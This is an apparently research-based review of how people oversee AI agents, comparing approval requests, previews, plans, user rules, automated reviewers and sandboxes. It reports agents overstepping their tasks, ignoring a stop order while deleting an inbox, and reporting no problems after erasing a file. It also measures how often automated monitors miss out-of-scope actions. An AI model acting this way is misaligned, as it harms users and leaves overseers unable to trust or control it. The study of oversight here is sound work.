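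In Anthropic's data, people most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some corrections may have involved dangerous actions, but most interruptions look like ordinary management of the work.

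Independent data shows a similar pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. These developers are early adopters, and a language model labeled the pushback, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

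Even so, users objected about ten times as often as they interrupted. They objected in their next message, after the agent had stopped and any commands in that turn had already run. Objecting afterward is a reasonable way to supervise code, since the developer can reject a bad change before anyone uses it. It works badly for payments or emails to clients. Even a user who is watching may be too slow to stop a deletion, which can finish before they have read the line announcing it.

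A product could therefore ask the user to approve irreversible actions and leave most others to monitoring. If irreversible actions are rare, the user would see far fewer requests, and each would be more likely to deserve attention. When Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls by its business customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude had to infer this from limited context, and the sample contained a lot of software work, so the share could be higher in an office that mostly sends messages.

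### Showing the effect instead of the command

Asking less often won't help users who can't tell what they are approving. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents show which files or resources an action will touch and what it will change. For a simple edit, the harness can display a diff, a line-by-line view of what it adds and removes. For an email, it can show the full text and every recipient, including how many people receive mail sent to an address such as "all-staff".

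The survey offers some indirect support. Developers who inspected diffs when reviewing code were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review: reading secrets, accessing personal or confidential data, changing live systems or their configuration, and running destructive or privileged commands. The associations were modest. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check before they approve.

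Another explanation is that cautious people both inspect diffs and read requests. The association also held for actions that read secrets such as passwords, which a diff can't reveal because it only shows changes to files. This suggests a difference between people, at least for this type of action. But developers who reviewed code carefully overall were not significantly more careful with approvals, so general caution doesn't explain everything. An experiment could settle this by giving some users previews and others only commands, then planting harmful actions in both groups. Wu and colleagues propose the hypothesis it would test, that previews improve decisions and don't just make people more confident.

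Users seem to engage more with a description of the work than with a command. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. The gap shows that the same users don't simply approve everything they are shown, but it doesn't measure how well they detect danger, because a plan gives them more to disagree with, including matters of taste.

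Previewing a program is harder than previewing an edit, because often nobody can know all the program's effects without running it. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts or rejects them. After the agent runs a program, the user sees a list of what the program changed, deleted or renamed. In the "cargo build" example, the list would include the altered command-line settings.

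Staging doesn't help with the SSH key, because the harm comes from reading it. YoloFS blocks the attempt and prompts the user to allow or refuse access to that file. This is still an approval request, but it identifies the key instead of the build command, so a user who only wanted to build a program has an obvious reason to refuse. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as with the usual safeguards and needed less input from the user. That result is about how often users were interrupted, and is little evidence of whether people make better decisions when they see an action's effects.

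People could also start skipping previews. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42.1% sometimes reduced or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. People may read a list of 200 changed files no more carefully than a long command, so a useful preview has to put the few consequential changes first.

The source of the preview also matters, because an agent can be wrong about its own actions. One developer in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted the agent to "clearly explain what it changed" before asking for approval. In one of the incidents that Zhong and colleagues collected, however, an agent reported no problems just after it had erased a file. A file system record would have shown the deletion.

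## Does advance notice of major changes help?

Advance notice probably helps when it comes early and lets the user correct what the agent intends to do. Developers mostly step in because an agent has misunderstood the task, and a danger warning would not reveal that misunderstanding. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) found that people finished simulated tasks sooner when the agent stopped for confirmation partway through instead of only at the end. The agent in that experiment waited for an answer. Researchers do not appear to have tested whether a message alone, or a message followed by a chance to object, reduces harm.

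### Four designs

Suppose the office worker's agent has found a €420 flight to Lisbon just as the worker goes into a two-hour meeting. What happens next depends on how the notice is designed.

| Design | Delay if the worker is at their desk | If the worker is away for two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Notify and proceed | None | The agent buys the ticket, and the worker finds out later |
| Notify and wait ten minutes for a veto | Up to ten minutes | The agent buys the ticket after ten minutes |
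| Stop until approved | However long the worker takes to answer | The agent buys nothing, and the fare may rise |
| Agree a plan at the start | The time it takes to read and correct the plan | The agent buys the ticket if it fits the plan |

Telling a worker about an action and then going ahead without waiting for a reply suits actions that the worker can reverse after a meeting, such as archiving newsletters, but not sending an email to a conference organizer, which the worker can't undo.

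Under a veto period, silence counts as consent, so the period protects only people who see the message in time. A longer period would protect more people but delay work that nobody objects to. When Grok Bot works unattended, an unanswered approval request expires, so silence counts as refusal. Few answers in the Microsoft survey by Choudhuri and colleagues favored a veto arrangement.

Waiting for approval is safest when the user is away, but it can hold up unrelated work, and frequent requests make users less attentive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's September 2026 model announcement, describes a compromise in which the model, working in Codex, can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If the user doesn't respond, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits on consequential decisions. In the example, it could keep archiving newsletters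 during the meeting and leave the ticket until afterwards.

If the worker and the agent agree on a plan first, the wait for approval comes at the start, when the worker has just described the task and is probably still at the keyboard. If the worker approves a direct flight for under €450, the agent can buy it later while they are in a meeting. But if the fare has risen to €600 by then, the plan no longer covers the purchase, and the agent has to ask, wait or decide for itself.

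Researchers could test whether notice or a veto period prevents harm by planting harmful actions in a set of tasks and counting how many take effect under each design. Some participants would need to be away from their desks, because the designs differ most then.

### Intent causes more trouble than danger

The reasons developers step in suggest what a notice should contain. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers most often stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task (65%), took a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or went beyond the changes they had asked for (51%). Fewer stepped in because the agent was about to modify files it should not touch (35%) or run a risky command (34%).

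A short statement of the agent's goal, approach and intended changes might let the user correct a misunderstanding of the task before any work begins, which a warning before a destructive command does not do. For example, the office worker's agent could write that it will book a flight arriving on Tuesday morning, when the conference starts. The worker, who has to speak at nine, could ask for Monday instead. That correction would keep the agent from booking the wrong flight and hotel and sending the wrong message to the organizer.

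OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, points to a similar cause. OpenAI simulated the model's behavior on its employees' coding tasks and looked for misaligned behavior, such as using privileged access without clear approval. OpenAI says such behavior in coding generally comes from overeagerness to finish and from reading instructions too permissively. An agent that wrongly believes it has permission has little reason to ask, but it might reveal the mistake by stating its assumptions at the start. Salerno and colleagues likewise recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

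When Wu and colleagues asked developers when an agent should pause and check in, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions. Danger still matters, because the survey counted developers rather than the harm from each mistake, and one deleted database can do more damage than fifty misread instructions.

Developers also tended to want pauses at the points where they had seen agents go wrong. Of those who had stepped in over misunderstood tasks, 66% wanted a pause when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of other developers. Of those who had stepped in because an agent changed too much, 59% wanted a pause when it departed from the original plan, compared with 34% of others. The gap was largest among those who had stepped in over excessive time or spending, 63% of whom wanted a pause when an agent took longer or spent more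 than expected, compared with 20% of others.

Wu and colleagues found no such link for risky commands. Perhaps developers want a pause before such commands whether or not they have ever had to stop one. Only 14 of the 70 combinations tested showed a clear association, and all of them are based on developers' own accounts of their work.

### Agreeing a plan first

Wu and colleagues suggest that agents confirm the goal and scope before starting, instead of only asking for approval of individual actions. They offer this as a design for others to test.

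Some research shows that people correct an agent's plan when given the chance. *Cocoa* (2024) tested a document editor in which a person and an agent plan a research task together and divide the steps between them. Participants accepted most of the agent's proposed steps as they were, but they also edited 28 steps, reassigned 15, added 12 and deleted four. A yes-or-no approval request would not have let them make these changes. The counts don't measure how many errors the changes prevented.

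People may also skip the plan and go straight to the result. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) studied prompts meant to make people think harder about an AI's plan for a piece of writing. Before seeing any of these prompts, four of the 12 people interviewed read the plan first, five concentrated on the draft and three used the plan mainly for reference. Skipping the plan does little harm when the result is a draft the user can still reject, but it is riskier when the result is a purchase.

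Even a user who reads the plan may need some control over how the agent carries it out, because an agent might follow a sound travel plan and still click on the wrong date. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an experiment with AI assistants for everyday tasks, treated user involvement in planning and in execution separately. Some participants could edit, add, delete or split steps in the plan, and some could correct the results as the agent worked.

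### When to check during a task

Zhou and colleagues began by watching eight people use three commercial agents on five tasks, including travel planning and invoice processing. Seven disliked waiting until the end to check the work. When the result was wrong, they usually went back through the agent's steps to find the first error, explained how to fix it and waited while the agent redid everything from that point.

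The researchers turned this pattern into a model that chooses when to ask the user. Each step has some probability of success, and one error makes every later state wrong. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the agent is still on track after five steps with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%, and after ten steps with a probability of only 35%. Suppose the user last confirmed step i and the next check comes at step j. The expected time to finish is then:

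T(i, j) = C(j) + P(no error by j) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [D(i+1 to m) + F(m) + R(m to j) + V(m−1)]

The sum covers every step m from i+1 to j. C is the time the user needs to confirm the result, D the time to find the error by inspecting steps, F the time to explain the correction and R the time the agent needs to redo the work. V(k) is the shortest expected time to finish from step k. Checking later means fewer confirmations but more steps to inspect and redo if something went wrong. The program works backward from the end of the task to find the best next check from each step.

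Zhou and colleagues then tested the model with 48 people from a university community. Participants supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images or played Overcooked, a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%). Participants confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to consider. Thirty-nine preferred the intermediate checks, seven the single check at the end, and two had no preference.

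The benefit depended heavily on when the agent made its mistake. The checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. This indirectly supports confirming intent at the start, since a misunderstood goal is an error made before the first step.

The time savings might be smaller with current agents. The researchers planted an error in six of each person's seven trials, and the model assumed that agents would complete only about a third of tasks without an error. Agents have become more reliable since, and a check only takes up time when the agent has made no mistake. The model would schedule fewer checks for more reliable agents.

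The model also measures only time, so a wrong flight adds only the time it takes to correct and redo the booking. The model is therefore a poor guide to payments and sent emails. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to it, and studying checks that are mandatory before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. In their survey, 83% of participants agreed that intermediate checks helped prevent harmful errors, but nothing in the simulated tasks could do real harm.

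### What companies measure

There is more published data on what happens when agents are instructed to ask than on how often they ask. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, in a usage study Anthropic published in February 2026, as tasks became more complex, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. This suggests the agent caught some uncertainty that users would otherwise have had to notice, but a request for clarification may not concern a consequential action.

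OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, written instructions on when to pause for the user's approval, such as before certain messages and purchases. The company tested its models with and without the policy in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software. The tasks were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, so the rates are not typical of everyday use.

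| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data disclosure | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy more than halved the overall rate of unintended outcomes for the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but made little difference to Astra, which already caused far fewer without it. It helped most with transactions, perhaps because a purchase is easy to recognize as important, while an email that gives away confidential data can look much like any other.

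These figures count outcomes but not how often the agent asked before acting. An agent that asked about every action might score well and still be unbearable to use, so a fuller test would also count unnecessary questions.

### Recognizing a major change

Unless checks follow a fixed schedule, advance notice depends on a rule or a model to identify significant changes. A rule can require notice before every payment, but it can't easily pick out the one message from the landlord's lawyer among 340 archived messages. A model can use context, but if it has misinterpreted the task, it may fail to flag a significant change. It may also fail to detect harm it has already caused.

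In OpenAI's tests, dots followed explicit changes to their limits more reliably than changes they had to infer. When OpenAI explicitly changed a dot's permissions partway through a task, the dot adapted correctly in all 17 cases. In a separate test, dots worked through a series of related tasks in which the limits often changed without the user saying so, and they had to infer the new limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. The share of runs with a moderate breach of scope, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, rose from 8.6% with five tasks between the first and the last to 19.7% with ten. OpenAI found no severe breaches in this test, but an agent that doesn't realize it has crossed a limit won't give notice of it.

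People also misjudge how significant a task is. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' experiment expected few checks on the shopping task because it seemed trivial, but agents often failed at it.

A notice can also describe the wrong action. In Zhou and colleagues' first study, the most frequent error was that the agent's description of a step didn't match what it had done. In one case, the activity list showed a click on July 4 as the start of a trip, but the screenshot showed July 9. A notice about a flight should therefore take the date and price from the booking page.

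The harness can handle some of this without relying on the model's judgment, because it can count money, messages, recipients and time. A rule could require notice before the agent spends more than €200 or archives more than 50 messages at once. That rule would cover the flight and the newsletters, but it would miss one email sent to the wrong client.

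## Do rules set in advance protect better than case-by-case approval?

Rules set in advance protect better than case-by-case approval only when they allow or block an action without asking the user, and people often choose rules that don't. In the most direct comparison so far, people who wrote their own rules stopped less overreach than people who had to approve or reject each action. Most of the rules only required the agent to ask, and the people who wrote them then approved two thirds of the overreach it asked about. Automated review catches far more of the plainly dangerous commands than the typical user does, but it often approves actions that go beyond a loosely worded request. It does much better when the user spells out the limits of the task.

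### How each method reaches a decision

*When Answering Is Administering* (2026), a study of permission settings in coding agents, describes standing rules that match calls by tool and sometimes by a pattern, such as one particular file. The harness combines the rules from the administrator, user, project and current session, and requests approval for any call that no rule allows.

A rule set in advance always allows or blocks the same action, so the user can know beforehand what the agent may do. But whoever writes the rule has to foresee what it will cover. If an office worker allows payments under €500, the agent can book the €420 flight to Lisbon that the worker wants, but it can also buy a €420 hotel upgrade that the worker never wanted.

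A rule about consequences, such as "never delete anything", also depends on software that can recognize which tools delete things. Yan built a prototype that uses a model to classify tools based on their descriptions. In simulated bans on each type of action, the prototype failed to stop 14% of the tools the bans covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

Automated review relies on a model's judgment instead. In Claude Code, as Anthropic described it in March 2026, read-only steps and other routine actions go ahead, and a second model judges the rest. That model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A quick first check errs toward blocking, and a slower second check reviews only the actions the first one flagged.

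The reviewer is instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, a developer's request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) doesn't authorize the agent to delete a batch of them. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route, but Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

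### What researchers propose and what companies offer

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026 for letting users set their own limits on agents. They compared how users express rules, how the system converts those rules into a form it can check, and how it enforces them. Six proposals let users write rules in ordinary language. Five take no rules from the user and instead predict them from the request or its context.

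Twelve proposals try to reduce the user's work, eleven express rules in a formal language with an exact meaning, and twelve enforce them through fixed code or the user's own decision instead of a model's judgment. No proposal does all three. Rules in everyday language are easier for most people to write than exact rules, but they need interpretation. Michael and Roesner still think a system could combine all three, since several proposals already combine two.

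Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. The five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried in May and June 2026 were generally better at this. But in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, an old session kept its access to a folder, and the researchers found no way to revoke that access within the app.

The commercial agents mostly left users to choose between frequent approval requests and automated review that they could barely adjust. Codex users, for instance, could turn automated review on or off for a session but not for individual tools. Claude's chatbot sometimes skipped approvals that the user had asked for. It created an email draft without asking when drafts were set to "Needs approval", and the researchers reproduced this at least three times before reporting it to Anthropic in July. An unapproved draft does little harm, but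 someone who picks that setting reasonably expects to be asked first.

These products change quickly, so some details may be out of date. People who don't write code now face this choice too. In October, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

### An experiment with three designs

To compare the approaches, Yan recruited US residents through the research platform UserTesting in August 2026, excluding anyone who worked in the software industry. Of the 121 people who finished, 113 met the criteria Yan had registered beforehand. They received $10 for a session that averaged about 11 minutes.

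Everyone supervised the same simulated assistant through the same day of 18 scripted actions. Eleven were needed for the assigned tasks, such as adding a trip to the calendar and booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach that the assistant attempted on its own initiative, such as buying a lounge pass and reading the user's private messages.

One group approved or refused every action. A second group had automated review, in which a model had judged each action before the study, allowing eight and sending ten to the participant. The third group set four standing rules before the day began, choosing whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never act for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories, such as looking up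 the travel time to the airport, ran automatically.

| Result | Approval of every action | Automated review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach actions carried out per person, out of 7 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

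After adjustment for differences between actions and their order, the share of overreaching actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower among people who set their own rules than among people who were asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was 14.5 points lower than among people with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead in every group.

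Rules cut the number of approval requests by about 40%, but they saved so little time that the difference could be due to chance. Yan expects the savings to grow with longer use, because people write the rules only once.

### Why "ask" rules stopped so little

The 35 people with rules faced 245 overreach actions between them. The rules sent most of these back to the user.

| Rule covering the action | Overreach actions | Carried out | Blocked |
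|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Participants personally approved 90% of the overreach that went ahead. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories.

An "ask" rule is case-by-case approval with an extra step at the start. If the assistant wants to buy a lounge pass, for example, the user still has to decide whether to approve it, just as they would without any rules. Only a "never" rule adds protection, and the actions that ran under "allow" rules canceled about half of that gain.

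This explains why the rules didn't beat approval of every action, but not why they did worse. If people with rules had approved requests for overreach at the same rate as people who reviewed every action, 40.3%, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, about as much as that group did. Instead, they approved 66.8% of these requests. Their approval rate was the highest of the three groups for each of the seven actions.

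| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Automated review | User's own rules ("ask" only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
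| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Part of the gap may come from who received the requests. Ten people had banned access to private data, so the assistant never asked them about bank transactions, and the people it did ask may have been more relaxed about privacy. But this can't explain the whole gap, because even if participants would have refused all 46 actions that their "allow" and "never" rules settled, they would still have approved 54% of the total.

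People who have written a rule may feel they have already dealt with the danger. A request may also seem more legitimate when it results from their own rule. Yan's experiment can't test either explanation.

Automated review had a similar weakness. The model flagged all seven overreach actions, but participants then approved them 46% of the time. They knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, but the requests described each action neutrally, without warning that it went beyond the task. A message such as "you didn't ask for this" might have led to more refusals. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions, including the ride to the airport.

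### Stating a preference and committing to it

Yan distinguishes having a preference about what an agent does from turning it into a rule for later cases. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle two examples in each category, using the same three options. People with rules gave different answers to the two examples in 66 cases, 53 of which became "ask" rules. This makes sense, because a single rule about spending can't both allow the ride someone requested and forbid extras they didn't request.

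But people also hesitated to set a rule when their answers agreed. In 22 cases, people gave the same answer to both examples, either "allow" or "never", but they set the matching rule in only 11 of them. Two examples are too few to establish a firm preference, though the result suggests that mixed cases aren't the only reason people choose "ask".

None of the necessary actions in the experiment involved private data, so a "never" rule for private data would have blocked all overreach of that kind without blocking anything necessary. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was reasonable because they couldn't know what would come up that day, but it meant they later had to judge requests that came with a plausible purpose, such as reading bank transactions to help with the trip budget. Participants approved 24 of the 56 requests for overreach of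 a kind they had earlier said an assistant should never carry out.

Those approvals may not all have been mistakes. In the experiment, overreach meant any action the task didn't require, and a user may want something they hadn't thought to request. For example, most people in every group approved the call to the airport. But leaving out that call doesn't change the order of the results. For the other six actions, people blocked about 68% of the overreach when asked to approve each action, 60% with automated review and 45% with their own rules.

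Yan's recruitment is another possible weakness. The software randomly assigned the people behind the first 100 submissions to groups, but Yan then recruited more people only for the group with rules, which had fewer usable responses. Only 16 of the 94 usable responses from the first batch came from people with rules, but the later recruits didn't create the result, because the gaps were slightly larger without them: 25 points against approval of everything and 19 points against automated review.

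There is fairly good evidence that these rules protected less than approval of every action, since that difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence that they protected less than automated review is weaker, since that difference was no longer significant after correction (p = 0.068).

Neither comparison is strong evidence about months of real use. Nobody's own money or messages were at stake, and 18 requests are too few to produce much of the approval fatigue that Anthropic's testers showed in longer sessions. Approving every action therefore probably looks better in a short experiment than it would in an office.

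People may not notice when a design protects them less. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, even though those with their own rules let the most overreach through.

Developers do set rules in advance, but the rules are often very permissive. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, about half of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). It said that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad in practice. When automated review is on, Claude Code ignores such rules and the reviewer judges those commands instead.

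### How often automated review gets it wrong

The error rate depends heavily on how clear the danger is. In August, Anthropic reported that automated review had blocked 89% of the dangerous commands planted in its testers' sessions, while the testers had refused 13.6%. In 800 cases the reviewer blocked a command that the tester approved, and in only six did the tester refuse a command that the reviewer allowed. The reviewer's performance also didn't decline in long sessions. But Anthropic had chosen clearly dangerous commands, so this was a relatively easy test.

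Real cases are harder. For its March report, Anthropic collected 52 actions in which Claude Code had gone too far during employees' work. The reviewer missed about nine of them (17%), and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as authorization.

Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. This supports automated review, but a model graded the harm, and people had chosen their own settings, so they may have used manual approval for riskier work.

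At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions from mid-May included at least one block, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. This suggests developers encounter the reviewer fairly often, but it doesn't show how many blocks were correct.

The reviewer did much worse on requests that left the limits unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for jobs such as restarting services and clearing out old files. Of the actions that exceeded the permitted scope, 81% went ahead. Among the actions it examined, the reviewer missed 70% of those out of scope and blocked 32% of those permitted. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were so different.

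### Telling the reviewer where the task ends

Much of this problem comes from what users leave out. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on recent versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The three products' reviewers approved 54% to 93% of the out-of-scope actions. They blocked permitted and forbidden actions at similar rates, so there was little sign that they could tell the two apart.

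In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old experiment files linked to a range of tickets, but didn't say whose. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files too, and the reviewer approved. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions the researchers recorded, 132 broke limits that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned.

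These may not all have been the reviewer's errors, since it could hardly enforce a limit that nobody had stated. A human assistant might have deleted the same files, though a careful one would have asked first. Replacing the reviewer with a stronger model from the same company didn't reliably help. Claude Code's misses fell, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict on many actions, which Claude Code treats as a block.

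Yang and colleagues then added one statement to each request. For the deletion task, the statement limited the agent to the user's own files in one environment and one project. The reviewers judged the same recorded actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
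| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, so the reviewers had not just become stricter. Some misses remained because the reviewer lacked information about what a command would affect. In others, Codex's reviewer identified that the user hadn't authorized an action but approved it because the likely damage seemed small.

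When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the limits stated, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Qwen Code improved less, from 21% to 49%, because of unrelated write errors.

This is the strongest evidence here for deciding in advance, but Yang and colleagues tested only complete and correct limits, which they derived from the answer key. A real user would forget some limits and might get others wrong.

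A limit for one task may also be easier to commit to than a permanent rule about all spending or all private data. The office worker knows what the Lisbon trip involves, so they could tell the agent to buy one flight for at most €450 and open only the organizer's emails. Yan suggests that rules specifying a recipient, an amount or a purpose might make people more willing to decide in advance. An experiment could test this by giving one group broad categories and another group limits for a specific task.

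### Agents that learn when to ask

Another approach is to infer the rules from how the user responds. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) built a coding agent that adjusts how often it asks. They first surveyed 21 experienced engineers, 11 of whom wanted an agent to check in at key milestones.

Hedwig separates firm limits from preferences. If a developer writes that the agent must never change files in a certain folder, the harness enforces the ban. A preference, such as reusing existing code where possible, goes into the model's instructions when relevant.

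For everything else, a small statistical model scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. In a demonstration, actions that scored above 0.90 ran without notifying the developer, those between 0.20 and 0.90 ran but appeared in a summary to review later, and those below 0.20 stopped for approval. Each decision the developer makes adjusts the scoring. The developer can also withdraw trust from one kind of change without resetting it for other kinds.

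Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with invented approval histories. For a cautious developer, a separate model classified four of the 11 changes as needing a check. Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code, working from written preferences, asked about only two of the four. For a permissive developer, no change needed a check, but Hedwig asked four times and Claude Code never did. The test counted only questions generated by Claude's model, not the harness's ordinary approval requests.

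The test had one run per condition and no real users, so it shows only that the mechanism can work, not whether past approvals are a sound basis for future permission. Hedwig inferred that a developer wanted fewer check-ins once they had approved at least 90% of actions. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests on average, so most might pass that threshold, including those who approve requests without reading them. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences.

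A system can reduce this risk by asking the user about uncertain cases, as *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) proposes for predictions about which data an agent may use. Yan suggests that the system propose a narrow rule when it detects a pattern and let the user confirm it. After several approved messages to the same colleague, for example, it could offer to allow messages to that colleague while still asking about new recipients. The user would see the rule before it took effect, but someone who approves requests without reading them might approve the rule the same way.

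## Which limits on actions hold when the agent makes a mistake?

Limits hold most reliably when the operating system or an outside service enforces them based on what an action does. Written instructions often fail, and filters that check a command's text can miss what the command will do. Even enforced limits can't stop a mistake that involves only permitted actions, and people switch them off when they block too much ordinary work.

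| Limit | What it checks | What it can't see | Useful work it can block | Public reports of a problem with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Nothing, since the model decides whether to follow it | Any action | Little | 56 |
| Rule on a built-in tool | The tool and often the file | Actions the agent takes through typed commands | Access that the rule's author didn't expect a task to need | 77 |
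| Filter on commands | The text of the command | The command's effect | Harmless uses of a banned program | 52 |
| Sandbox | Each attempt to open a file or connect to a network | Whether permitted access serves the task | Tests and builds that need something outside | 41 |

The counts come from the incident study by Zhong and colleagues, and one report can appear in several rows.

### What public reports can show

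Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where developers share code and report bugs. The others came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses, including Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

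Of the 290 reports, only 158 describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing that it caused harm. The researchers analyzed 100 reports by hand to define their categories. An agent then labeled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its labels.

Many reports had more than one cause. The model was a cause in 168, the harness in 218 and the user in 105. When the model was at fault, it usually took a wrong action on its own (130 reports) rather than following instructions injected by an attacker (21). The wrong actions included pursuing a different goal from the user's (76), going beyond the task (50) and misusing a tool (27). In one case, a misplaced quotation mark or similar error made a command wipe an entire drive.

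These reports are much better evidence of how each limit fails than of how often it fails. The numbers aren't failure rates, because nobody knows how many sessions went well, and people rarely have a reason to file a report when a limit works. Claude Code may have the most reports simply because it has many users. The GitHub reports may also exaggerate the harness's share of the blame, since people often file them to get the harness's developers to fix something. For the same reasons, the table doesn't show that sandboxes fail less often than tool rules.

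### A written instruction and a deleted inbox

Models ignored an instruction in 38 reports and lost one in 28, and some reports involved both. Instructions were usually lost because the harness had condensed a long session. Even when the instruction is still there, the model may acknowledge it and then act against it. One agent wrote that it gets absorbed in the problem and will "skip the step of checking the rules", although a model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence of the cause.

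In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage email and calendars, deleted more than 200 emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, TechBriefly (2026) reported. Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". OpenClaw had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox before she connected it to her real one.

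Yue's screenshots showed the agent carrying on while she ordered it to stop by instant message (Krebs on Security, 2026). She wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). She later called the episode a "rookie mistake".

Yue believes the larger inbox caused the harness to condense the session, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. If so, the agent may no longer have had the instruction when it began deleting. Her weeks of testing would then have given little assurance, because the test inbox was too small to trigger condensing.

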